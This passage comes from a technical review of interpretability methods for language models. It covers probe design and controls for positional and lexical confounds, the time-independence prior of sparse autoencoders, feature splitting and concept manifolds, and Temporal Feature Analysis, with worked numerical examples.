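The bell curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, this formula scores 0.95 against the model's average probabilities over the 20 groups. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position, while keeping the other two signals, lowers the score to 0.85. A rule that uses only position and picks exactly one group scores 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The comparison uses averages over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so the 0.95 does not mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

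The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the balance between the signals changed in longer texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, Gemma-2-2B retained almost no positional information about the first half of the list, except for the very first group. The lexical signal also weakened. They suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

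## Probing for concepts that change with context

T-Tech's probes may have tracked the number of characters remaining in a line instead of the number used. Such mix-ups are common with context-dependent concepts because these concepts usually change together with other things, like the position in the text or the nearby words, and a probe will use whatever predicts the labels best.

### Setting up a probe

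For example, a probe could track whether the customer in a support chat has asked for a refund yet. The label is "no" at every token up to the request and "yes" at every token after it. Each label must follow from the text up to that token, because causal attention prevents the activation there from depending on later text.

The researcher then chooses the tokens at which to read activations. Many studies use the last token of a prompt, since attention there can draw on the whole text, but the last token itself can correlate with the label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found this problem in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. An SAE feature that responds mostly to punctuation could therefore classify the texts with an AUC of 0.82.

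A researcher can pool many tokens, for example by averaging their activations, instead of choosing one. This helps when nobody knows which token carries the concept, but it hides where the concept appeared. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that after averaging over French passages, a response to French nouns looks the same as a response to French verbs. The problem is worse when the concept changes within the text. If the refund request comes at token 300 of 400, three quarters of the averaged activations come from before the request and have the label "no".

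The training and test data should come from different documents. Two activations a few tokens apart in the same chat are so similar that a probe trained on one could label the other from that similarity alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, avoid this by dividing their questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is tested on activations from a text it was trained on.

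For the refund concept, a logistic probe computes p = σ(w · x + b), the probability that the label at activation x is "yes". Training chooses w and b to minimise

L = −average of [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (α/2)|w|²

where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With natural logarithms, a "yes" example adds 0.11 to the average if p is 0.9, but 2.30 if p is 0.1. The last term discourages large weights, and α sets how strongly. Mehrafarin and Konstas choose α using the training groups alone and train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

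The test should include contexts that differ from the probe's training data in ways that matter for the concept. For refunds, these could be chats from another company, or chats in which a customer asks about the refund policy without wanting a refund. If the probe passes, the last step is to intervene on the direction to find out whether the model uses it.

### Probes with only a few inputs

A k-sparse probe has non-zero weights on at most k of its inputs. With k = 1, it tests whether a single neuron or SAE feature can identify the concept. Finding the best set quickly becomes harder as k grows, because 2,304 inputs form about 2.7 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. A common shortcut is to rank the inputs by how much their averages differ between positive and negative examples, keep the top k, and fit a logistic probe to those. Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact search for small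 k. For larger k, they trained a series of probes, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Broad properties of the context, such as whether a text is Python code, often seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers. In early layers, many neurons responded to several unrelated phrases, and identifying a phrase required a combination of neurons.

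A sparse probe's mistakes can suggest which concept a neuron responds to. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that it finds. A neuron with high recall but low precision on refund requests may respond to complaints in general, while the reverse suggests a narrower concept, such as refund requests that mention a credit card. Low precision shows up only if the negative examples include cases that activate the neuron. If they include no complaints without a refund request, a complaint neuron will look like a refund neuron.

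A concept that scores low at k = 1 may still be represented by several features together, as the character count was.

### A probe that reads only position

Refund requests tend to come late in a chat. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens labeled "yes" and 1,000 labeled "no", with 800 of the "yes" tokens after token 100 and 800 of the "no" tokens before it. A probe that ignores the words and predicts "yes" only after token 100 is right in 1,600 of 2,000 cases, or 80%. Balanced classes do not prevent this, and testing on new chats does not either, because requests come late in those too.

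Position matching removes the advantage. After token 100 there are 800 "yes" tokens and 200 "no" tokens, so the researcher keeps 200 of each, and does the same before token 100. The position rule is then right on only half of the remaining 800 examples, but matching discards 60% of the data. In practice the bands need to be narrower, since "yes" tokens could still come later than "no" tokens within each band.

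Researchers who write their own prompts can avoid the problem. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses prompts that place 20 objects in lettered boxes and randomises the order of the objects between prompts. A box's place in the list then doesn't help a probe predict which object is in the box.

Words can mislead a probe as well. "Refund" and "money" are more common after a request than before it, so a probe could score well by recognising a few tokens. A same-token contrast keeps the current word fixed while the concept changes:

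- "I want my money back. Where is the"
- "I want my parcel today. Where is the"

Both texts have eight words and end in "the", so neither the current token nor its position can explain a difference between their activations at that word. The probe could still be responding to the earlier word "money" rather than to the request. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with a different use of probes, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. For refunds, this could be a classifier that uses only word counts from the preceding text, without any activations.

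### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus accuracy on the control task.

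A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a gap (called selectivity) of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any set of labels for the words.

But this control would not reveal the position problem. The random word labels don't depend on position, so a probe that uses only position would score about 50% on a two-label version of the control. Since it scores 80% on refunds, its selectivity would be about 30 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe.

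Mehrafarin and Konstas based their control on position instead. They had models write out their reasoning for problems from 25 tasks, then copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each activation by whether the second run gave the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so position alone predicts the label to some extent. To measure this effect, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the real labels, so position accounts for little of the result.

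Many context-dependent labels stay the same for long stretches, and shuffling individual tokens would break them up. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffles whole sequences of labels between texts. In one task involving parity (whether a running count is odd or even), control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where position alone would give 50%. The real probes scored at least 99.97%.

Some researchers doubt that control tasks measure what Hewitt and Liang intended. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who already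 has the activations. A control based on position avoids part of this dispute because it tests one specific alternative explanation.

### A direction that fails later in a conversation

Good controls show that a probe works in contexts like the ones tested, but a conversation can move beyond those contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes-or-no questions and wrote a second version of each with the opposite answer. They gave the model each question with both answers and trained a logistic probe on the activation at the answer token to separate factual from non-factual answers. Because "Yes" and "No" appeared equally often in each class, the probe could not separate the classes using the token alone.

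Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe for factuality on questions without any preceding conversation. When they added a short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the assistant gives two reversed answers, the probe rated false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. It may have learned to recognise the expected answer, which is normally the true one. To prevent this, the researchers added opposite-day questions to the training data with labels based on the real facts, and used the resulting probe for their main tests.

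They replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the assistant talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After each turn, they calculated a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [ score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer ]

A question adds 3 to the margin if its factual answer scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are reversed. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic under discussion became negative. The model's own answers also became less accurate. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% without a conversation to 95% after either one. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions.

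The length of the conversation can't explain this, because general questions asked at the same point kept their positive margin. Answers about the conversation's topic moved to the wrong side of the direction, but other answers stayed where they were, so the direction still partly worked. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect.

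An intervention's effect could also reverse. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same intervention still pushed it towards "Yes" after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the chakra conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts. Their main probes read activations after the answer is already in the text, so they cannot easily show whether those activations influence what the model says, and asking a question may itself change the activations. They also do not know what mechanism causes the reversal. It was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and mostly absent in one with 4 billion. The chakra results are more convincing than the results on model consciousness, because the correct answer to whether a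 model is conscious is disputed.

### Probes on SAE codes

If the features of an SAE matched real concepts, a probe that used a few of them might need less training data and work better in new contexts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five kinds of probe on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

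To keep the comparison fair, they picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average performance. Including them did not help with small training sets or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in their French translations.

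Pooling initially seemed to favour SAEs. At the last token, SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers took each feature's highest value over the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6%. But the SAE probes could now draw on every token while the raw-activation probes still had only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

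score = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + … , with aₜ proportional to exp(q · xₜ)

The vectors q and v are learned in training and are the same for every text. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Dictionaries that use neighbouring tokens also need to be compared with a baseline that has access to the same tokens.

Each of these datasets has one label per text, so the results do not show how well SAE codes track a concept that changes from token to token. When data are plentiful, SAE probes unsurprisingly do worse than probes on the activations. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks.

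Work from 2026 supports the main finding but limits how far it extends. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true concepts are known. Logistic probes reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. This suggests that noisy labels in real datasets don't fully explain the gap. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the negative results are compatible with studies in which SAE features made good classifiers, because those studies used different pooling, features and baselines. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes also fail on new combinations of concepts, so a probe that beats an SAE may still be unreliable in new contexts.

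### Tracking objects through a text

A probe may also fail because the model has not computed the concept at the token being probed. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used prompts that list the contents of seven boxes, state changes such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" and end with "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the". One set predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. The other predicted only whether each object was in the box named at the end of the prompt.

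For objects mentioned in the prompt, the probes for all the boxes stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B (guessing gives about 12%), while the probes for the box being asked about came close to 90% (guessing gives 50%). Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of every box. Probes on the earlier phrases that describe the changes did not find the updated contents either.

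OthelloGPT seems to do the opposite, since its activations encode the whole board. But the legal moves in Othello depend on the whole board, whereas the question in each of Tang and colleagues' prompts concerns one box. A researcher could use the preceding text to label every token of such a prompt with the contents of every box. Low probe accuracy on these labels might mean that the model doesn't compute them all, rather than that the probe is weak.

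### Information that the model does not use

Training a probe uses only activations and labels, so the probe may find a direction that the model's later layers don't use. Tang and colleagues found a case of this in phrases that remove objects. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect that the jar had left Box 2 from the activation at "jar" and, even more accurately, from the activation at "2".

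To find out which of these the model relies on, they erased the directions the probes used. For a single direction w of length 1, the edited activation is

x′ = x − (w · x)w

so erasing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Erasing the information at the object word in early layers made the model list the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not bring the object back. The probes had found the information in both places, but the model's answer depended only on the one at the object word.

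The mark at the object word records that the object was removed but not which box it was removed from, which explains a mistake that probe accuracy alone would not have predicted. If a hat is in Box 3 and the prompt includes an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0, the model should still list the hat in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may not use the information, or it may have another copy along a different direction. *Refit the Probe* states the problem in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Training a new probe after the erasure can show whether the concept is still readable.

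A probe's weights can also give the wrong direction for an intervention. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is just that noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the concept changes only the first number. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for Llama-3.1-8B, the weights had a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the direction along which successful and failed activations differ.

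They therefore built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of the failed activations from the average of the successful ones, and turned the model's last activation before its answer towards that direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. Building these directions requires knowing which activations led to the correct answer, so the directions may simply encode that answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even though a single linear probe per task could separate successful activations from failed ones.

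## What sparse autoencoders assume about time

The contents of an SAE's dictionary depend on the training objective. Lubana and colleagues argue that this objective assumes the concepts at one token in a text are independent of those at every other token. That would make SAEs a poor match for language model activations, which have much in common with the activations at earlier tokens. Their derivation is mostly correct, but it rules out less than they suggest.

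### The objective as a statement about probability

An SAE consists of a dictionary D and an encoder that computes a code zₜ from each activation xₜ. Over a text of T tokens, training minimises

loss = sum over t of [ |xₜ − Dzₜ|² + λR(zₜ) ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R is a penalty that discourages active features, and λ sets its weight.

The same formula arises from a question about probability. Suppose each activation equals Dzₜ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every dimension. The probability of an activation given its code is then

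P(xₜ | zₜ) ∝ exp(−|xₜ − Dzₜ|² / 2σ²)

Suppose also that, before anyone sees the activation, codes with a high penalty are less likely than codes with a low one:

P(zₜ) ∝ exp(−λR(zₜ) / 2σ²)

This second formula is called the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the product of the two formulas. The negative logarithm of that product, multiplied by 2σ², is |xₜ − Dzₜ|² + λR(zₜ) plus a constant, so the code with the lowest loss is the most probable one. Finding it is called maximum a posteriori estimation. Olshausen and Field interpreted sparse coding this way in 1997, in work on the brain, and Lubana and colleagues extend the interpretation to a whole text.

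The loss adds up the penalties of the separate tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product. The prior for the text is therefore

P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

When the joint probability factorises like this, the codes at different positions are independent, and the factor has the same form at every position (Proposition 4.1 in "Priors in Time"). For example, if the penalty R is the sum of the feature values, a feature for French text that stays at 2 for ten tokens gives a total penalty of 20. Ten unrelated features that each take the value 2 at one token also give a total of 20. The prior makes both sequences equally likely, although real passages of French usually last longer than one word.

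### Four sparsity rules

Lubana and colleagues show that all four common kinds of SAE have a prior of this form. ReLU SAEs set negative feature values to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs also remove values below a learned threshold. TopK SAEs keep the K largest values at each token, while BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest values across a batch of tokens.

| SAE | Penalty R(z) | Constraint | Active features at a token |
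|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sum of the feature values | None | Varies |
| JumpReLU | Number of active features | None | Varies |
| TopK | None | Exactly K active features at every token | K |
| BatchTopK | None | K active features per token on average | Varies, with mean K |

BatchTopK fits the proposition only approximately, because it fixes the total number of active features in a batch, so each token's count depends on the others. In a batch of two tokens with K = 20, a token that uses 30 features leaves 10 for the other. This dependence hardly matters in a batch of thousands of tokens. Lubana and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for each active feature, which makes the counts independent.

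It follows that the number of active features has the same prior distribution at every position. The effective dimension of activations grows along a text, and Lubana and colleagues think this conflicts with a constant prior, but the growth does not show that later activations contain more concepts.

### What the prior leaves open

A prior describes what is likely before the data are seen, so the codes of neighbouring tokens can still be correlated after encoding. If ten consecutive activations point strongly along the direction for French, omitting the French feature from any of their codes would cause a large reconstruction error, so the best codes include it at all ten tokens. The encoder is also a fixed function of the activation, so similar activations usually get similar codes, and any context in an activation can pass into its code.

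The number of active features can also change along a text. In a JumpReLU SAE, activating a feature lowers the loss whenever it reduces the squared error by more than λ. If activations late in a text contain more concepts, more features will meet this condition there. Only TopK prevents this, because it fixes the number of active features at each position. Plotting the average number of active features against position for a JumpReLU or BatchTopK SAE would show whether the number changes.

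The prior matters most when several codes fit one activation about equally well. In the earlier example with three features, the codes (5, 4, 0) and (2, 0, 5) gave the same reconstruction, but the second had the lower penalty. A method that used earlier tokens might choose (5, 4, 0) if its two features had been active at the previous token, but an SAE has no term for this. Leaving it out seems to make reconstruction only slightly worse, since the previous token's features barely reduced the error in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

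The probabilistic reading is also only one way to justify the objective. A researcher may penalise active features because sparse codes are easier to inspect, without assuming anything about how concepts follow one another in text.

### A circle with too small a budget

Lubana and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 concerns activations that lie on a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface. Let m be the number of dimensions in which an activation can move while staying on the manifold (1 for a circle, 2 for a sphere), and let K be the sparsity budget. The proposition states that if K is too small compared with m and the reconstruction error is low, some nearby points must have different sets of active features, which is called support switching. The proof is by contradiction. If the same K features were active at all points in a neighbourhood, their reconstructions would fill at most K dimensions,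 too few to match activations that vary in m dimensions.

The main text states the result for K ≤ m, but the proof in the appendix covers only K < m. The claim can fail when K = m. For example, activations along a straight ray have m = 1, and one feature reconstructs them all perfectly. A circle also has m = 1, but one feature cannot reconstruct it because it curves.

Suppose seven feature directions, perhaps one for each day of the week, are spaced 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart around a circle of radius 1. If only one feature can be active, the best code uses the direction nearest the point. A point on the circle at an angle δ from that direction gets a feature value of cos δ and a squared error of sin² δ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where δ is 25.7° and about 19% of the squared length is lost. The average loss is about 6%.

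The codes distort the circle more than this error suggests. Points at 25° and 26° have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but their codes have a similarity of 0 because they lie on either side of a border, where one activates only the first feature and the other only the second. Points at 0° and 25° both activate only the first feature, so their codes have a similarity of 1. Lubana and colleagues describe this effect as a loss of local geometry.

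A budget of two is enough to avoid it. For a point at angle θ between the first two directions, which are α = 51.4° apart, the values

z₁ = sin(α − θ) / sin α and z₂ = sin θ / sin α

reconstruct the point exactly. The code moves from (1, 0) at the first direction through (0.55, 0.55) halfway to (0, 1) at the second. The codes at 25° and 26° now have a similarity above 0.999. When the point passes the second direction, z₁ has already fallen to zero and the value of the third feature starts to rise from zero. The set of active features has switched, but the code has changed continuously. Support switching is therefore not enough to destroy local geometry. The damage in the first case came from values jumping between zero and about 0.9.

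A standard encoder, which applies one linear map and then sets some values to zero, can only approximate these formulas. Real SAEs can also use many more features per activation, often between 20 and 256, but those features have to represent every concept in the activation, so there could still be too few for any one curve.

### Feature splitting without time

With a budget of one, a larger dictionary can reduce the error by cutting the circle into smaller pieces. Fourteen directions bring the maximum error down to 5%, and 28 bring it down to about 1.3%. Researchers have seen something similar in language models and call it feature splitting. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate features for its digits and letters. Lubana and colleagues cite splitting as a likely result of the mismatch between SAEs and the structure of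 text over time.

But *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the penalty alone can cause splitting. Suppose dogs have the direction (1, 0) and labradors add (0, 1), so that a mention of a labrador gives the activation (1, 1). With one feature for each direction, the code is (1, 1), which sums to 2. If the labrador feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reproduce the activation alone with a value of 1.41. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that is inactive for labradors, which is known as feature absorption. More generally, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. In a wide enough dictionary with a very small penalty, splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has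 its own feature.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. There were no violations on the kind of web text used in training, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an ideal dictionary rather than to a particular encoder. The argument does not depend on the order of tokens, so shuffling every activation in the training data would leave it unchanged.

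Splitting also occurs when there is no sequence. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which produce a single vector for a whole text. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew, then came back in the largest ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. Peng and colleagues conclude that models have a stable set of basic features, and that a large enough SAE recovers both broad and narrow ones.

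This result seems to contradict Dorrell's, possibly because the two theories limit codes differently. Dorrell penalizes the total of the feature values, so the code (1, 1) for a labrador gets a larger penalty than a single value of 1.41. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features, so a code can use both "dog" and "labrador" without penalty if it stays within the limit. Whether broad features remain may therefore depend on the sparsity rule as well as the size of the dictionary.

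### How SAEs represent curved concepts

An SAE with low reconstruction error has kept most of the geometry, even if no single feature reveals it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks how the dictionary's features represent a curve or surface, and distinguishes three cases. In capture, a small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole surface, and their values vary continuously along it. In shattering, different regions activate almost entirely different features, as in the circle with a budget of one. In dilution, many features overlap across the surface, and no small group can reconstruct it.

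They first built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs with 512 features came closest to capturing the shapes with a budget of about four active features. Smaller budgets shattered the shapes and larger ones diluted them, so raising the budget solves the problem in Proposition 4.2 only up to a point.

Bhalla and colleagues studied real activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that vary one concept, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Activations for temperatures and ages lie roughly along lines, those for days of the week around a circle, and those for years along a helix. Moving an activation along one of these curves, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, smoothly changed the model's predictions, so the curves matter for its output.

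They then trained five kinds of SAE with budgets of 64 to 256 features. For each concept, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed the curve. The reconstruction kept improving long after the group had more features than the number of dimensions the curve needed, which is dilution. For the concept of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. A feature that responds to 1987, 1997 and 2007 would look odd to anyone who examined it alone.

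Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups without labels by fitting a model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The model accounts for how often each feature is active and for indirect links through other features. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions by cosine similarity worked poorly, because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

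These results weaken the case that time causes the fragmentation. In the prompts about days, the name of the day comes at the last token, where the researchers read the activation, so the concept did not depend on distant text. The SAEs still spread the circle over many features. When an SAE scatters a structure that a model has inferred from a long prompt, the structure's curvature may be the cause, rather than its dependence on context.

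### Features that are active much of the time

Ordinary SAEs learn some dense features, even though a sparsity penalty might be expected to suppress concepts that are present at most tokens, such as position in a paragraph. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define dense features as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had regarded these features as artefacts of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, erased the directions of its dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense features. When they instead erased the directions of equally many ordinary features, the new SAE did learn dense features. The activations themselves therefore contain directions that matter at many tokens.

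Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature values cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features for a quantity that can be positive or negative. For a single dimension, Dorrell finds that one feature is best if the quantity differs from its lowest value at fewer than half of the tokens. Otherwise, two features with opposite directions are best, and adding a third never helps.

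Several dense features depend on context. In layers before the tenth, some track the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Features that track the distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. Adding line breaks for formatting did not disrupt the paragraph features, so they seem to follow actual paragraphs rather than line breaks.

In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found pairs of features that stay active over long stretches and switch when the topic changes. The meaning of each feature varies from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one news story, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed activations towards one feature of a pair and asked a language model which feature's example passages the resulting text resembled. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the answer was unclear in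 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they cannot rule out that these pairs encode something general that is hard to name. Still, like the character-count features, the pairs depend on context even though the SAE had no access to neighbouring tokens. Their meaning is easy to miss because researchers usually label a feature by looking for what its examples from many texts have in common.

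### Why word-level detail dominates

Despite these exceptions, SAE codes mostly reflect individual words. Lubana and colleagues split Gemma's activations into a slowly and a quickly changing part of equal energy. They compared each part with the SAE codes using CKA, a measure that is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens. ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK codes all scored 0.54 with the fast part, but only 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part. In stories, the codes grouped tokens by word, so instances of "and" ended up together whatever was happening in the plot. Lubana and colleagues measured this around the middle of the model, and suggest that the assumptions of SAEs may suit deeper layers, where the model may discard context it no longer needs to predict the next token.

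In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) saw the same tendency in Pythia-160M. When they plotted an ordinary SAE's codes for the last 20 tokens of exam questions, the codes clustered by part of speech and hardly at all by subject or question. Like Lubana and colleagues, they attribute this to SAE training ignoring the order of tokens.

Comparing whole codes can make context look weaker than it is. Suppose every code has five active features with the value 1, four for the current word and one for the scene. Two different words in the same scene share one feature, so their similarity is 0.2. Two instances of "and" in different scenes share four features, so their similarity is 0.8. The codes will cluster by word, even though a probe that reads only the scene feature would identify the scene every time.

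In other cases the scene may really be missing from the code, and the reconstruction error could explain this without any reference to time. Suppose an activation consists of five perpendicular components of length 2 that describe the current word and one of length 1 that describes the scene. Omitting a word component adds 4 to the squared error, while omitting the scene adds only 1. If the code can include only five components, the best code omits the scene at every token, even if the scene lasts for 200 tokens. If it can include six, the best code includes the scene, although the SAE still has no information about token order. Training SAEs with different limits and testing each with a sparse probe for the scene would therefore help separate the two explanations. If a higher limit is enough to recover the scene, the objective did not need a term for time.

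## Temporal Feature Analysis: splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

An SAE with a small sparsity budget may leave out a story's scene because features for the current word use up the budget. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA) predicts part of each activation from earlier activations and applies the budget only to the remainder, so a scene that continues from earlier tokens no longer competes with the current word for features. Lubana and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers often divide a changing signal, such as sound or video, into a slow part that can be predicted from recent history and a fast part that is new. The conference version of their paper calls the method "Temporal SAE", but it is different from the similarly named T-SAE of Bhalla and colleagues.

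### The algorithm

TFA first encodes the current activation and all earlier ones with a linear map and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero:

eₜ = ReLU(Dᵀxₜ)

D is the dictionary, as in an SAE. An attention layer then combines the encoded earlier activations into a predictable code pₜ:

pₜ = aₜ₁Ve₁ + aₜ₂Ve₂ + … + aₜ,ₜ₋₁Veₜ₋₁, with aₜₛ proportional to exp(Qeₜ · Keₛ / √d)

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The current activation provides the query, and the earlier activations provide the keys and values. Multiplying the code by the dictionary gives the predictable component, Dpₜ.

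TFA subtracts this component from the activation and encodes the remainder with a TopK or BatchTopK SAE that uses the same dictionary:

nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ))

Here σ keeps only the largest values, nₜ is the novel code and Dnₜ is the novel component. Training minimises

loss = average over t of [ |xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)|² + λR(nₜ) ]

The sparsity penalty R applies only to the novel code. With TopK and BatchTopK, R is zero and a cap on the number of active features replaces it. The predictable code can use any number of features without penalty.

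For example, suppose a story alternates between a kitchen and a garden. The three numbers in an activation stand for the kitchen, the garden and the word "spoon", and the dictionary has one feature for each. The two earlier activations are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the current one is (2, 0, 1). If we leave out the learned matrices and the scaling, the dot products of the current activation with the earlier ones are 4 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The predictable component is (1.96, 0.04, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0.04, −0.04, 1). If only one feature can be active, the novel code is (0, 0, 1), and the squared error of the full reconstruction is about 0.003. An ordinary SAE with the same limit would represent only the kitchen, for a squared error of 1.

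### A projection onto the past, not a forecast

If the current activation in this example were (0, 2, 1), the predictable component would be (0.04, 1.96, 0), even though the earlier activations are the same. A forecast made from the earlier activations alone would be the same in both cases, but TFA's query contains the current activation, which determines which parts of the past the attention layer retrieves.

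The predictable component is what can be reconstructed from earlier activations when the current activation is used to select among them, so Lubana and colleagues' description of it as what "can be inferred from the context" is too strong. It cannot include "spoon", since no earlier activation contained that word. But it can switch to the garden at the token where the story returns there, even if nothing in the text signaled the return. A smooth or stable predictable component is therefore not evidence that the model expected what came next. Using the previous activation as the query would turn TFA into a forecast, and the increase in error would show how much the current activation contributes.

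TFA isn't an exact projection either. The projection that accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance used the best possible weights for each target, positive or negative. TFA computes its weights with one learned rule for all texts, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Lubana and colleagues call the result a convex combination of past data, meaning a weighted average. But Luo and colleagues note that the predictable code can contain negative values, which no average of non-negative codes could produce, so the attention layer must also transform the codes it averages. In an exact projection, the predictable and novel components would always be perpendicular. TFA's loss doesn't require this, but Lubana and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only −0.02 between them.

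### Reconstruction compared with ordinary SAEs

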